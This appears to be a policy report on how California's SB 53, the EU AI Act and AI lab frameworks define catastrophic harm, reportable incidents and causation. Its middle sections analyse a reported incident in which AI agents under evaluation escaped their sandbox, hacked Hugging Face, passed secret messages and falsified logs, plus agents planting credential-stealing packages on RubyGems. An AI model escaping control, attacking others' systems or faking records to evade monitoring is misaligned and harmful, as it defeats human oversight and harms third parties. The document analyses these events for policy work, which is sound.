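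Power grids have had accidents like case C without frontier AI. On August 14, 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without alerting the operators, who didn't realize that their power lines were going out of service. Once the failure spread beyond Ohio, it took only minutes to cascade through the grid, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. That estimate exceeds SB 53's death threshold, but even if a frontier model had been running the alarms under the same supervision, the blackout would not have met the act's definition, for the same reasons as case C.

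Critics of Perrow's theory include researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Both are complex and tightly coupled but have had few serious accidents, which the researchers credited to training, redundancy and a habit of reporting errors. Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure, so the theory is better at explaining past accidents than at predicting how often new ones will happen. Perrow distinguished accidents in which several failures interact from those in which one part fails. The simplest version of case C, with one misread sensor, is the second kind.

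The theory still gives assessors a reason to examine both a model and the system around it. AI may also add complexity of its own. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges with each level of capability.

### Whether other law already covers accidents

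A natural objection is that accidents don't belong in a law on catastrophic risk, because product liability and sector regulators already deal with them. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Sector regulators set rules for industries such as aviation, medicine or electricity, and they know far more about a power grid than an AI developer does. If developers also had to assess grid accidents, they could duplicate the regulators' work and do it worse.

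The reply is strongest where a capable regulator exists. After the 2003 blackout, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards for the US grid, which took effect in 2007. A utility that handed control to an AI agent would still have to meet them. But those standards bind the companies that own and run the grid, not the developer of a model they use. If the same flaw appeared in grids, hospitals and banks, each regulator would see only the failures in its own sector. Congress also acted only after the blackout, and waiting for an accident before regulating is a poor approach when the accident could be much larger.

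Product liability has more gaps. Gervais and Nay write that US courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, so victims had to prove negligence and tie it to a specific human error. They report that courts have begun to consider product design and foreseeable use in recent AI cases, including the wrongful death suit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The EU has gone further with a directive that expressly treats software as a product and requires member states to have the new rules in place by December 9, 2026.

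Victims who sue an AI company need evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when only the company has the records of a model's design and training. "Impossible" is too strong, since courts can order companies to hand over documents, but a lawsuit over a frontier model would be slow and expensive.

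Courts can also limit liability for this kind of accident. A 1977 blackout left most of New York City without power for about a day, and a jury in one lawsuit found the utility, Con Edison, grossly negligent. But in 1985 New York's highest court held that Con Edison owed nothing to a 77-year-old tenant who had fallen on dark basement stairs, because his landlord was the customer for that part of the building. The court worried that the company's liability would otherwise have no sensible limit. Many of the 300 victims' families in case C could face a similar argument.

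### A bill without the mental element

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from July 2026 that any state could adopt, would remove most of these obstacles. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. The bill treats developing and releasing such models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes blasting with explosives.

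Under the bill, victims would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". Developers could not defend themselves by showing that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly or had its own intent. The bill therefore makes it unnecessary to decide whether a model had intent or whether an operator's approval was meaningful.

It keeps a severity condition, which a harm can meet in any of four ways:

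- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or from one developer's models over any 12 months, and property damage is also totaled over 12 months. Case C would qualify, with 300 deaths and a disrupted power grid. Case B, the hospital model, would also qualify, because 6,000 deaths over two years means at least 3,000 in one of those years. Case A's 400 deaths would count too if the model caused them. Case E would still not qualify, because it involves no deaths or property damage.

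Under the bill, victims must still show that the model caused the harm, and the developer in case C could blame the sensor or the operator. The bill also exempts companies that use a model from the liability it creates, although they could still be liable under other laws. The utility in case C decided how many approvals to expect in a shift, so it may have been better placed than the developer to prevent the accident. The Future of Life Institute responds that developers now use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

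Strict liability doesn't require anyone to assess a risk in advance. The institute expects it to make developers improve safety before release, which is plausible for a blackout. At the roughly $13 million per death that US transport regulators use, 300 deaths would cost $3.9 billion, enough to justify a lot of testing. A million deaths would cost $13 trillion, more than any developer could pay. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, further deaths don't increase the amount it pays. The model bill does not require developers to carry insurance.

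## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their isolated test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. No deaths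 or injuries are known.

Unlike the five test cases, the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach really happened, and officials in California and the EU had to work out whether their laws required OpenAI to report it.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines what developers must assess separately from what they must report. They must assess catastrophic risks, which are harms that might happen, and report to the state's Office of Emergency Services any "critical safety incidents" that have already happened. The breach had some features of three of the four kinds of incident listed in AGORA's copy of the law.

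| Kind of incident | What the breach had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights | Death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | An autonomous cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control | More than 50 casualties, or over $1 billion in property damage |
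| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents that faked parts of their own activity logs | Agreement that this showed increased risk |

Under the second kind, the breach involved two of the three types of conduct that SB 53 lists and fell short only on the amount of harm. Under the third, one injury would have been enough. If the agents had looked for the test answers on a hospital's server instead, and the intrusion had delayed treatment for one patient, who then got worse, OpenAI would probably have had to report it to the state. The victim would have been different, but the models' behavior and the failure of OpenAI's controls would have been the same.

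Only the fourth kind requires no harm, so it offered the best argument for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes agents that left each other secret messages and falsified their logs, which sounds like deception meant to defeat monitoring. But the fourth kind has an exception for deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. It had not told them to leave the test environment or fake their logs. A developer's lawyer could still argue that a hacking test with the safeguards turned down invites models to get around controls of every kind.

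The harder condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives no baseline for the increase and no way to measure it. A developer could argue that stealing test answers is very different from killing 50 people. The better argument is probably that hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack and hide it from their developer would be hard to stop if they attempted something worse. Still, a developer that reports only when it is sure would not have reported the breach.

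### What officials and legislators made of it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins, such as a criminal stealing an employee's password, but it is a weaker reason for not reporting this hack, because the AI models were the attackers and their developer had lost control of them.

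Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when SB 53 passed. By her account, the thresholds were meant for models more dangerous than any that existed in 2025. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

State senator Scott Wiener still called SB 53 strong in a July interview with KQED. By September he was arguing that the governor should never have vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which he believed would have covered the breach. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna wanted federal regulation instead. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats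 changed.

Wiener is probably right about SB 1047, although the breach would have fallen far short of that bill's "critical harm" too. The bill separately required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It defined these as events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. Nobody had to be hurt first. But a developer could have contested whether the breach qualified, because "demonstrably increases the risk" leaves room for much the same dispute as SB 53's fourth kind of incident.

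The breach wasn't a catastrophe, so it doesn't show that 50 deaths or $1 billion is the wrong threshold for one. But legislators also made harm the main test for reporting, which has a different purpose. According to SB 53's findings, timely reports let the government respond if frontier models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. The breach was evidence of such capabilities. When reporting depends mainly on injuries, the government can't count on receiving such evidence until someone is injured.

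### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach. Whether it had to is less clear, as the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results:

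- **Death or serious harm to a person's health.** The breach is not known to have caused either.
- **A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. The word "irreversible" would also seem to exclude most outages that engineers can repair.
- **An infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.** Bastians and Herbosch see no sign of a serious enough infringement in the public record. The answer might have changed if the agents had taken a large amount of personal data, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right.
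- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** "Property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the breach damaged none.

The EU's definition is far broader than California's in one respect, because a single death is enough. Read literally, it could cover each of the 6,000 deaths in case B and the fatal blackout in case C, neither of which fits SB 53. Yet it may miss the break-in at Hugging Face. It sets no minimum loss for property, but on the physical reading it excludes stolen data. SB 53 counts intangible property, which would seem to include stolen data, but only when the loss exceeds $1 billion.

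Bastians and Herbosch trace the mismatch to how the EU drafted the act. Legislators first wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models but kept the definition of a serious incident that they had written for AI systems.

#### How cybersecurity breaches come in

The Commission has tried to close the gap through its guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as examples. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own parameters out of a secure environment.

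This wording may cover only attacks on a model, which would exclude the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch reply that the "self" in "self-exfiltration" shows that a model can carry out the breach. This only weakly supports their reading, because a model that exfiltrates itself breaches its own developer's security, not another company's. The EU's Code of Practice offers stronger support. Signatories agree to report when their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code elsewhere lists cyber offense by models as a risk they must always assess.

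Neither document binds a court, but the Commission's reading matters a lot in practice because the Commission is the only enforcer of the act's rules for these models and OpenAI has signed the Code. Neither document settles how bad a breach must be to count as serious. Bastians and Herbosch suggest some signs that this one was serious, including the number of agents, their escape from isolation and their falsified transcripts. Reporting under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report when in doubt.

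#### Unreleased models

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI may have had to file the report only because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Since an indirect contribution is enough, Sol's part could bring the whole incident under the act. OpenAI would then have had to describe the internal model too, because a report without it would have left out most of what happened.

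If the internal model had acted alone, the reporting duty would be much more doubtful. Some lawyers argue that a model headed for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but that argument doesn't cover a model meant only for internal use. Internal models are often a company's most capable, and they may run with weaker safeguards during tests, as the models in this breach did. Bastians and Herbosch would extend the duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect within the EU, though they aren't sure the act's current text allows it.

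### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

Two earlier incidents involving OpenAI came to light later. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch, and has not said whether it reported the Australian one.

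The RubyGems incident fits the EU's four results no better than the Hugging Face breach does. The agents damaged no physical property, and a package registry is not obviously critical infrastructure. Under the Commission's guidelines, its classification depends on whether flooding a registry and trying to steal passwords is a "serious cybersecurity breach". A developer could argue that it isn't if the attempts failed. But a failed attempt may be as informative about a model as a successful one, because success depends partly on the target's defenses.

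A health portal seems closer to what the drafters had in mind. An attack that stopped patients from getting treatment could count as harm to health, and one that exposed their records might involve their rights. But the people affected would mostly be in Australia, and a European definition based on EU obligations and infrastructure may not cover them, even if the same model is sold in Europe. The victims' country makes no difference to an assessor who wants to know what the model can do.

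Mission Local also reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, which the public learned about from Reuters. It adds cases of unauthorized access by models from Anthropic and Meta. SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either. Together they make it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face breach as a freak event that no drafter could be expected to provide for.

### OpenAI's request and the danger of drafting from one case

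On August 21 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law.

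One objection is that OpenAI would benefit commercially from the rules it requested. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an AI executive argues that large companies can absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI described its new security measures as expensive and a cause of delay. The objection would matter less if the new duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework does. But SB 53's duty to report incidents already applies to frontier developers of any size. In either case, OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't determine whether its proposal is good.

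OpenAI's proposed definition would count conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because it allows a report before anyone suffers harm. Apart from that word, the definition describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly. It would probably cover the attempts to steal credentials through RubyGems. It would not cover a model that falsified its logs but stayed inside OpenAI's own network, or an agent that shut down part of a power grid without taking any data.

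One case is enough to prove that a definition has a gap, but it is weak evidence of the gap's size. Nobody knows how many similar incidents there have been, because the public has heard mainly of those that companies chose to disclose or that reporters uncovered. METR's investigation covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

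The breach also tests only some of the conditions in a definition. It was sudden, it had an obvious victim, and the models responsible belonged to one company. It therefore provides a lot of evidence about severity thresholds and exceptions for evaluations, but almost none about harms like case D, in which several governments' decisions combine to start a war, or case E, in which people lose control over 20 years. A legislature could fix every problem the breach exposed and still leave out both kinds of harm.

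Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the breach as an example of the danger. They had drafted the bill before they knew about the breach; the draft was dated July 13, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require developers to report events that kill at least 10 people or do $100 million in damage, a model that sabotages an order to shut down, a model that conceals its abilities or activity from monitors, and any loss-of-control scenario. That list is broader than California's, and the last two items seem to describe the breach. But the breach might still go unreported, because the bill exempts events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a structured test when they escaped. Unlike SB 53, the bill doesn't limit this exception to tests designed to elicit the behavior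 in question.

### The executive order and the diagnosis of the gaps

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. One of these changes was an updated definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order also covered independent auditors based inside AI companies, independent checks on the companies' safety documents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. A governor can't amend a statute by executive order, so SB 53's definition did not change.

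The Institute for Law & AI responded with *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. The paper identifies three major defects in the reporting rules, only one of which concerns the definition.

The first is that the thresholds are too high or too uncertain. The institute is worried about espionage as well as escapes like the one at OpenAI. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would often have no duty to report it, because the theft itself doesn't injure anyone. By the time somebody used the stolen model to hurt people, a report would be of little use. The deception clause avoids this problem, but the institute argues that developers can't judge with confidence whether an incident has materially increased catastrophic risk.

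The second defect is that SB 53 requires too little in a report. A developer only has to state when the incident happened and why it is reportable, describe it in "short and plain" terms, and note any link to internal use of the model. Adding to the report later is optional, and SB 53 doesn't authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation. If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI could have complied by telling the state much less than it voluntarily told the public.

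The third is that the state can share little of what it learns. It may pass reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers whose systems might have the same weakness. The public gets an anonymized annual summary.

SB 53 gives the state another way it might have learned of the breach. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These can include the risk that a model will get around its developer's oversight. But developers summarize only the assessments they have done, and the institute points out that a company could limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

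The institute also noted that public information doesn't confirm that the internal model behind most of the breach was above the 10²⁶ threshold for training computation. If it was not, an injury caused by that model alone would not have had to be reported, because SB 53 only encourages reports about smaller models. The institute would extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models and make certain events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm.

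### What had changed by December

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 10, 2026), defends SB 53's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues say the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy while AI is changing too fast for legislators to be sure what to require. They call it a critical first step, but write that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This information is important to their approach because officials can't check claims about incidents they don't know about.

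California released its recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes broader incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as before release, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the recommendations "excellent", according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

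Britain was at an earlier stage. On the same day, a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which lists ten gaps in AI regulation. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and the sixth is the need for mandatory incident reporting.

California enacted two related laws in September. SB 813 sets up certification for independent organizations that check AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The executive order sets deadlines of May and December 2027 for the main steps in carrying them out. Neither law changes the definition of a critical safety incident, so on the state's reading, another breach like the one at Hugging Face would still not have to be reported.

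## Causal tests and structural harm

Investigators could trace the Hugging Face breach to particular models from one company. Other grave outcomes could not be traced this way, because several developers, customers and governments would each have contributed to them. Whether a harm definition covers these outcomes depends partly on its causal condition, the link it requires between a model and the harm.

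### The causal conditions in use

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without the model (Anthropic, 2023). In a footnote, Anthropic described "broader societal processes" in which AI might play an indirect role as important but outside the policy's scope. The 2026 version has neither causal requirement.

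SB 53 sets a weaker causal test, under which a developer's work with a model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm. OpenAI uses the same phrase in its governance framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's RAISE Act originally set a narrower standard, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. New York has since adopted California's definition.

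OpenAI's "net new" criterion compares the outcome with what people could have done in 2021 without frontier AI.

Under Anthropic's old test, an assessor imagines the world without one model, and under OpenAI's, without any frontier AI. SB 53's wording doesn't clearly require any such comparison, which matters a great deal when a harm has many causes.

### Where the but-for test fails

Anthropic's requirement that the harm would not have occurred without the model is what lawyers call the but-for test. A suspected cause passes the test if removing it, and leaving everything else as it was, would have prevented the harm. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist who would otherwise have crossed safely, running the light is a but-for cause of the injury.

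Many philosophers define harm itself in a similar way. On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A surgeon who amputates an infected leg leaves the patient worse off than before, but does no harm on this account if the patient would otherwise have died.

Both ideas fail when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people shooting a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot is a but-for cause of his death, and neither shooter has left him worse off than he would otherwise have been.

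With AI, the causes of a harm could be loads on a shared system. Suppose a payment network collapses when its load reaches 100, and agents from five developers each add 25, for a total of 125. If an assessor tests for causation by removing developers from the scenario, the result depends on how many are removed at once. The network still collapses without any one developer, because the other four add 100, but removing any two lowers the load to 75 and prevents the collapse.

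| Comparison | Load before and after | Does removal prevent the collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one developer, keep the other four | 125 → 100 | No |
| Remove any two developers | 125 → 75 | Yes |
| Remove all five | 125 → 0 | Yes |

None of the five is a but-for cause, so under Anthropic's old definition each developer could correctly report that its model posed no catastrophic risk of this kind, even though the network would still collapse.

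Anthropic recognized part of this problem in 2023. Another footnote in the policy excluded other advanced AI systems from the baseline for its safety levels, because a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. That baseline works for Parfit's kind of case. If two companies' models can each teach someone to make a pathogen, leaving one out of the baseline shows how much danger the other adds. The baseline doesn't work for the payment network, since one developer alone adds 25 and the network can carry that easily. An assessor would clear each developer whether or not the baseline included its rivals.

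### What formal accounts of harm repair

Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act makes no difference by itself. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the payment network, any two developers form such a group. There are ten such pairs, and every developer belongs to four of them.

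The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of causation gives the same result. It uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. A set of events counts as a cause if changing those events, perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values, would have changed the outcome, and no smaller set would do. Any two developers' loads together meet this definition, so each developer is part of a cause.

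In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern built a definition of harm on this account of causation. Roughly, an event harms someone if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being.
2. The event, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome as opposed to a better one.
3. The alternative would not have left the person with something even worse.

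The default also deals with another weakness of the counterfactual account, which treats every failure to help as a harm. If a company delays a medical model for a month, some patients may be worse off than if it had released the model on time. If the default is ordinary care, patients who still get it have not been harmed. But somebody has to choose the default, and people who disagree about what a developer owes the public will choose differently. The choice is easy for the payment network, because people expect a working network.

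Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson took a more quantitative approach in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). They compare an action with a default action and count only the losses:

harm = E[max(0, U* − U)]

Here U is how well things went for the person, U* is how well they would have gone under the default action, and E is the average over everything uncertain.

In one of their examples, half of all patients with a disease recover untreated. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms none. An assessor who looks only at average outcomes would miss this difference, and could also miss the harm done by a hospital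 model that saves more people than it kills.

If the default is adding no load, this formula assigns each developer zero harm in the payment network case, because the network collapses either way. When applied to two developers acting together, it counts the whole loss. Both formal accounts can therefore capture this harm by testing groups of actors as well as individuals.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) had earlier proposed a way to divide responsibility within such groups. A person's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that includes them and whose removal would have prevented the outcome.

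| Developers adding 25 each | Total load | Smallest group whose removal prevents collapse | Responsibility of each | Share of the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 125 | 2 | 1/2 | 20% |
| 6 | 150 | 3 | 1/3 | 17% |
| 10 | 250 | 7 | 1/7 | 10% |

Suppose a harm occurs only if at least four developers contribute to it. If exactly four do, each is a but-for cause, because the harm would not have occurred without that developer. If a fifth joins, the danger grows, but none of the five is a but-for cause, because the other four would have been enough. A harm definition that depends on the but-for test would therefore cover less as more companies contributed to the harm.

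### Whether "materially contribute" escapes the problem

It probably does, at least for five developers. Courts have long known that the but-for test fails when a harm has many causes, and they have used looser wording to avoid this problem.

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a British steelworker fell ill from breathing silica dust. His employer was not at fault for most of the dust, but the rest came from grinders whose dust extraction the employer had failed to maintain. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from the grinders had materially contributed to the disease. One judge wrote that any contribution was material if it was more than negligible.

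The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, has an example with almost the same structure as the payment network. Three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and it rolls off. One person's push would not have been enough, but any two people's would have been. The *Restatement* treats all three as causes.

Under California's standard jury instruction on negligence, jurors decide whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Judges can add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, but they are supposed to omit this sentence when several independent causes were each enough to produce the harm. A developer might cite that optional sentence to argue that SB 53 requires but-for causation. The argument would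 be fairly weak, because the legislature chose "materially contribute" when it could have written "cause". The act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which implies that combined harm counts if it did.

The wording is less helpful when the shares are tiny. If 500 companies each added 0.25 to the load, the total would again be 125, but each company's share would be only 0.2%, which each could call immaterial. Frontier developers are few, so their shares will often be large. The problem is more likely to arise among the thousands of businesses that use their models, and SB 53 doesn't regulate most of those businesses.

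Even if the collapse of the payment network passed the causal test, it would still have to involve conduct on the act's list. Agents that overload a network by sending ordinary payments aren't attacking it, stealing from it or evading anyone's control.

### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI's "net new" criterion avoids the five-developer problem differently. Applying it means hypothetically removing all frontier AI at once, which lowers the load from 125 to 0, so the collapse counts as net new.

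The fixed date also lets the test detect risk that builds up over several generations of models. Suppose a novice had a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with the tools of 2021, each new generation adds three percentage points, and a company treats an increase of ten points as dangerous. No model crosses that threshold when compared with the generation before it, but the fourth generation is 12 points above the 2021 level and does cross it. OpenAI keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats in its governance framework, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons.

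A fixed baseline can become outdated. If scientists publish a dangerous method in 2027, it will still look new compared with 2021, even though withholding a model would no longer keep the method from anyone. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by letting a model's safety level fall if dangerous information spread or defenses improved, as long as the information hadn't spread through other companies' language models.

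Competition can reintroduce the but-for test at a later stage. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards would also have to stay stronger than the other developer's. These limits are serious, but in the payment network, the fifth developer could meet the condition on overall risk just by pointing out that the other four had already brought the load to 100.

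Anthropic moved in the same direction in 2026, for a reason that resembles the five-developer example. It argues that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. It therefore no longer commits to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. But it commits to reporting when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

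Reporting the absolute risk improves on the 2023 definition because it keeps the danger visible regardless of who else contributes to it. Basing decisions on the marginal argument is still risky, since every developer can make that argument at the same time. If all five do, the total load is still 125, even though each is right that its own contribution is 25.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

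Many harms with several causes can also be traced to earlier incentives, which Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe drew attention to in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that the two usual categories of AI risk, accidents and misuse, both focus on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's circumstances and how those circumstances affect the way people build and use technology.

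The fatal Uber crash in Arizona can be described as an accident or in structural terms. Described as an accident, it happened because the software failed to recognize a pedestrian in time and the safety operator wasn't watching. But Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the software was driving, to prevent erratic stops. An investigator interested in structure would ask why the company accepted that trade-off, and whether competition to put driverless cars on the road had encouraged it.

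Incentives play some part in almost every accident, so "structural" can become a label for everything. For a harm definition, it is more useful to limit the term to harms produced by the incentives and interactions of many actors, with no single misuse or malfunction as the cause. Fixing any one fault would leave the danger from such harms largely in place.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classified large-scale AI risks by accountability in *TASRA* (2023). They asked whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as a unit, and whether they mean to cause it. The table compares their six types with SB 53's list of conduct.

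| Type | What happens | Fit with SB 53's list |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators produce the harm and nobody is uniquely accountable | Poor, unless one model does something on the list |
| Bigger than expected | AI that its creators thought would have little effect has a large one | Covered if the model evades control, but not for most mistakes |
| Worse than expected | AI meant to have a large effect turns out to be harmful | The same |
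| Willful indifference | Creators knowingly accept harmful side effects, such as pollution or misinformation | Poor, since most side effects are not on the list |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals use AI to do harm | Good for the four weapon types, weaker for other crimes that people direct |
| State weaponization | States use AI in war or repression | Partial, with lawful federal activity excluded |

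Structural harm mostly belongs in the first row. The classification is useful here because people can name the risk without first finding a culprit. It is less useful for estimating how likely a harm is. A single event can also fit more than one type as people learn more about it.

### Case D

In case D, rival states remove human review from their AI-assisted warning systems, each because the others have, and a false alarm starts a war. The arithmetic below uses invented figures for two states. Each state's system has a 2% chance per year of producing a convincing false alarm. Human reviewers catch 95% of these alarms, and any they miss leads to war.

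| | Chance of war per year | Result for the state with review | Result for the state without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 0.2% | −2 | – |
| One drops it | 2.1% | −46 | +4 |
| Both drop it | 4% | – | −40 |

Each state loses 1,000 points in a war, so a 0.2% chance of war is an expected loss of 2 points. If only one state drops review, it can respond faster, which gains it 25 points, and its rival loses 25.

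If its rival keeps review, a state gets +4 by dropping review and −2 by keeping it. If the rival has dropped review, the state gets −40 by dropping it too and −46 by keeping it. Each state therefore does better by dropping review whatever the other does, but when both drop it, each gets −40 instead of the −2 it would get if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When both drop review, the chance of war over 20 years rises from about 4% to about 56%.

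Somebody could still classify case D as an accident, because one false alarm set off the war. The alarm passes the but-for test, since there would have been no war that day without it. But preventing that alarm would have left both states with a 4% risk the following year. The test's result also depends on which event the assessor removes. If three rivals would have sold the state a similar system, the developer's sale of the model fails the test, because the war may have been just as likely without it.

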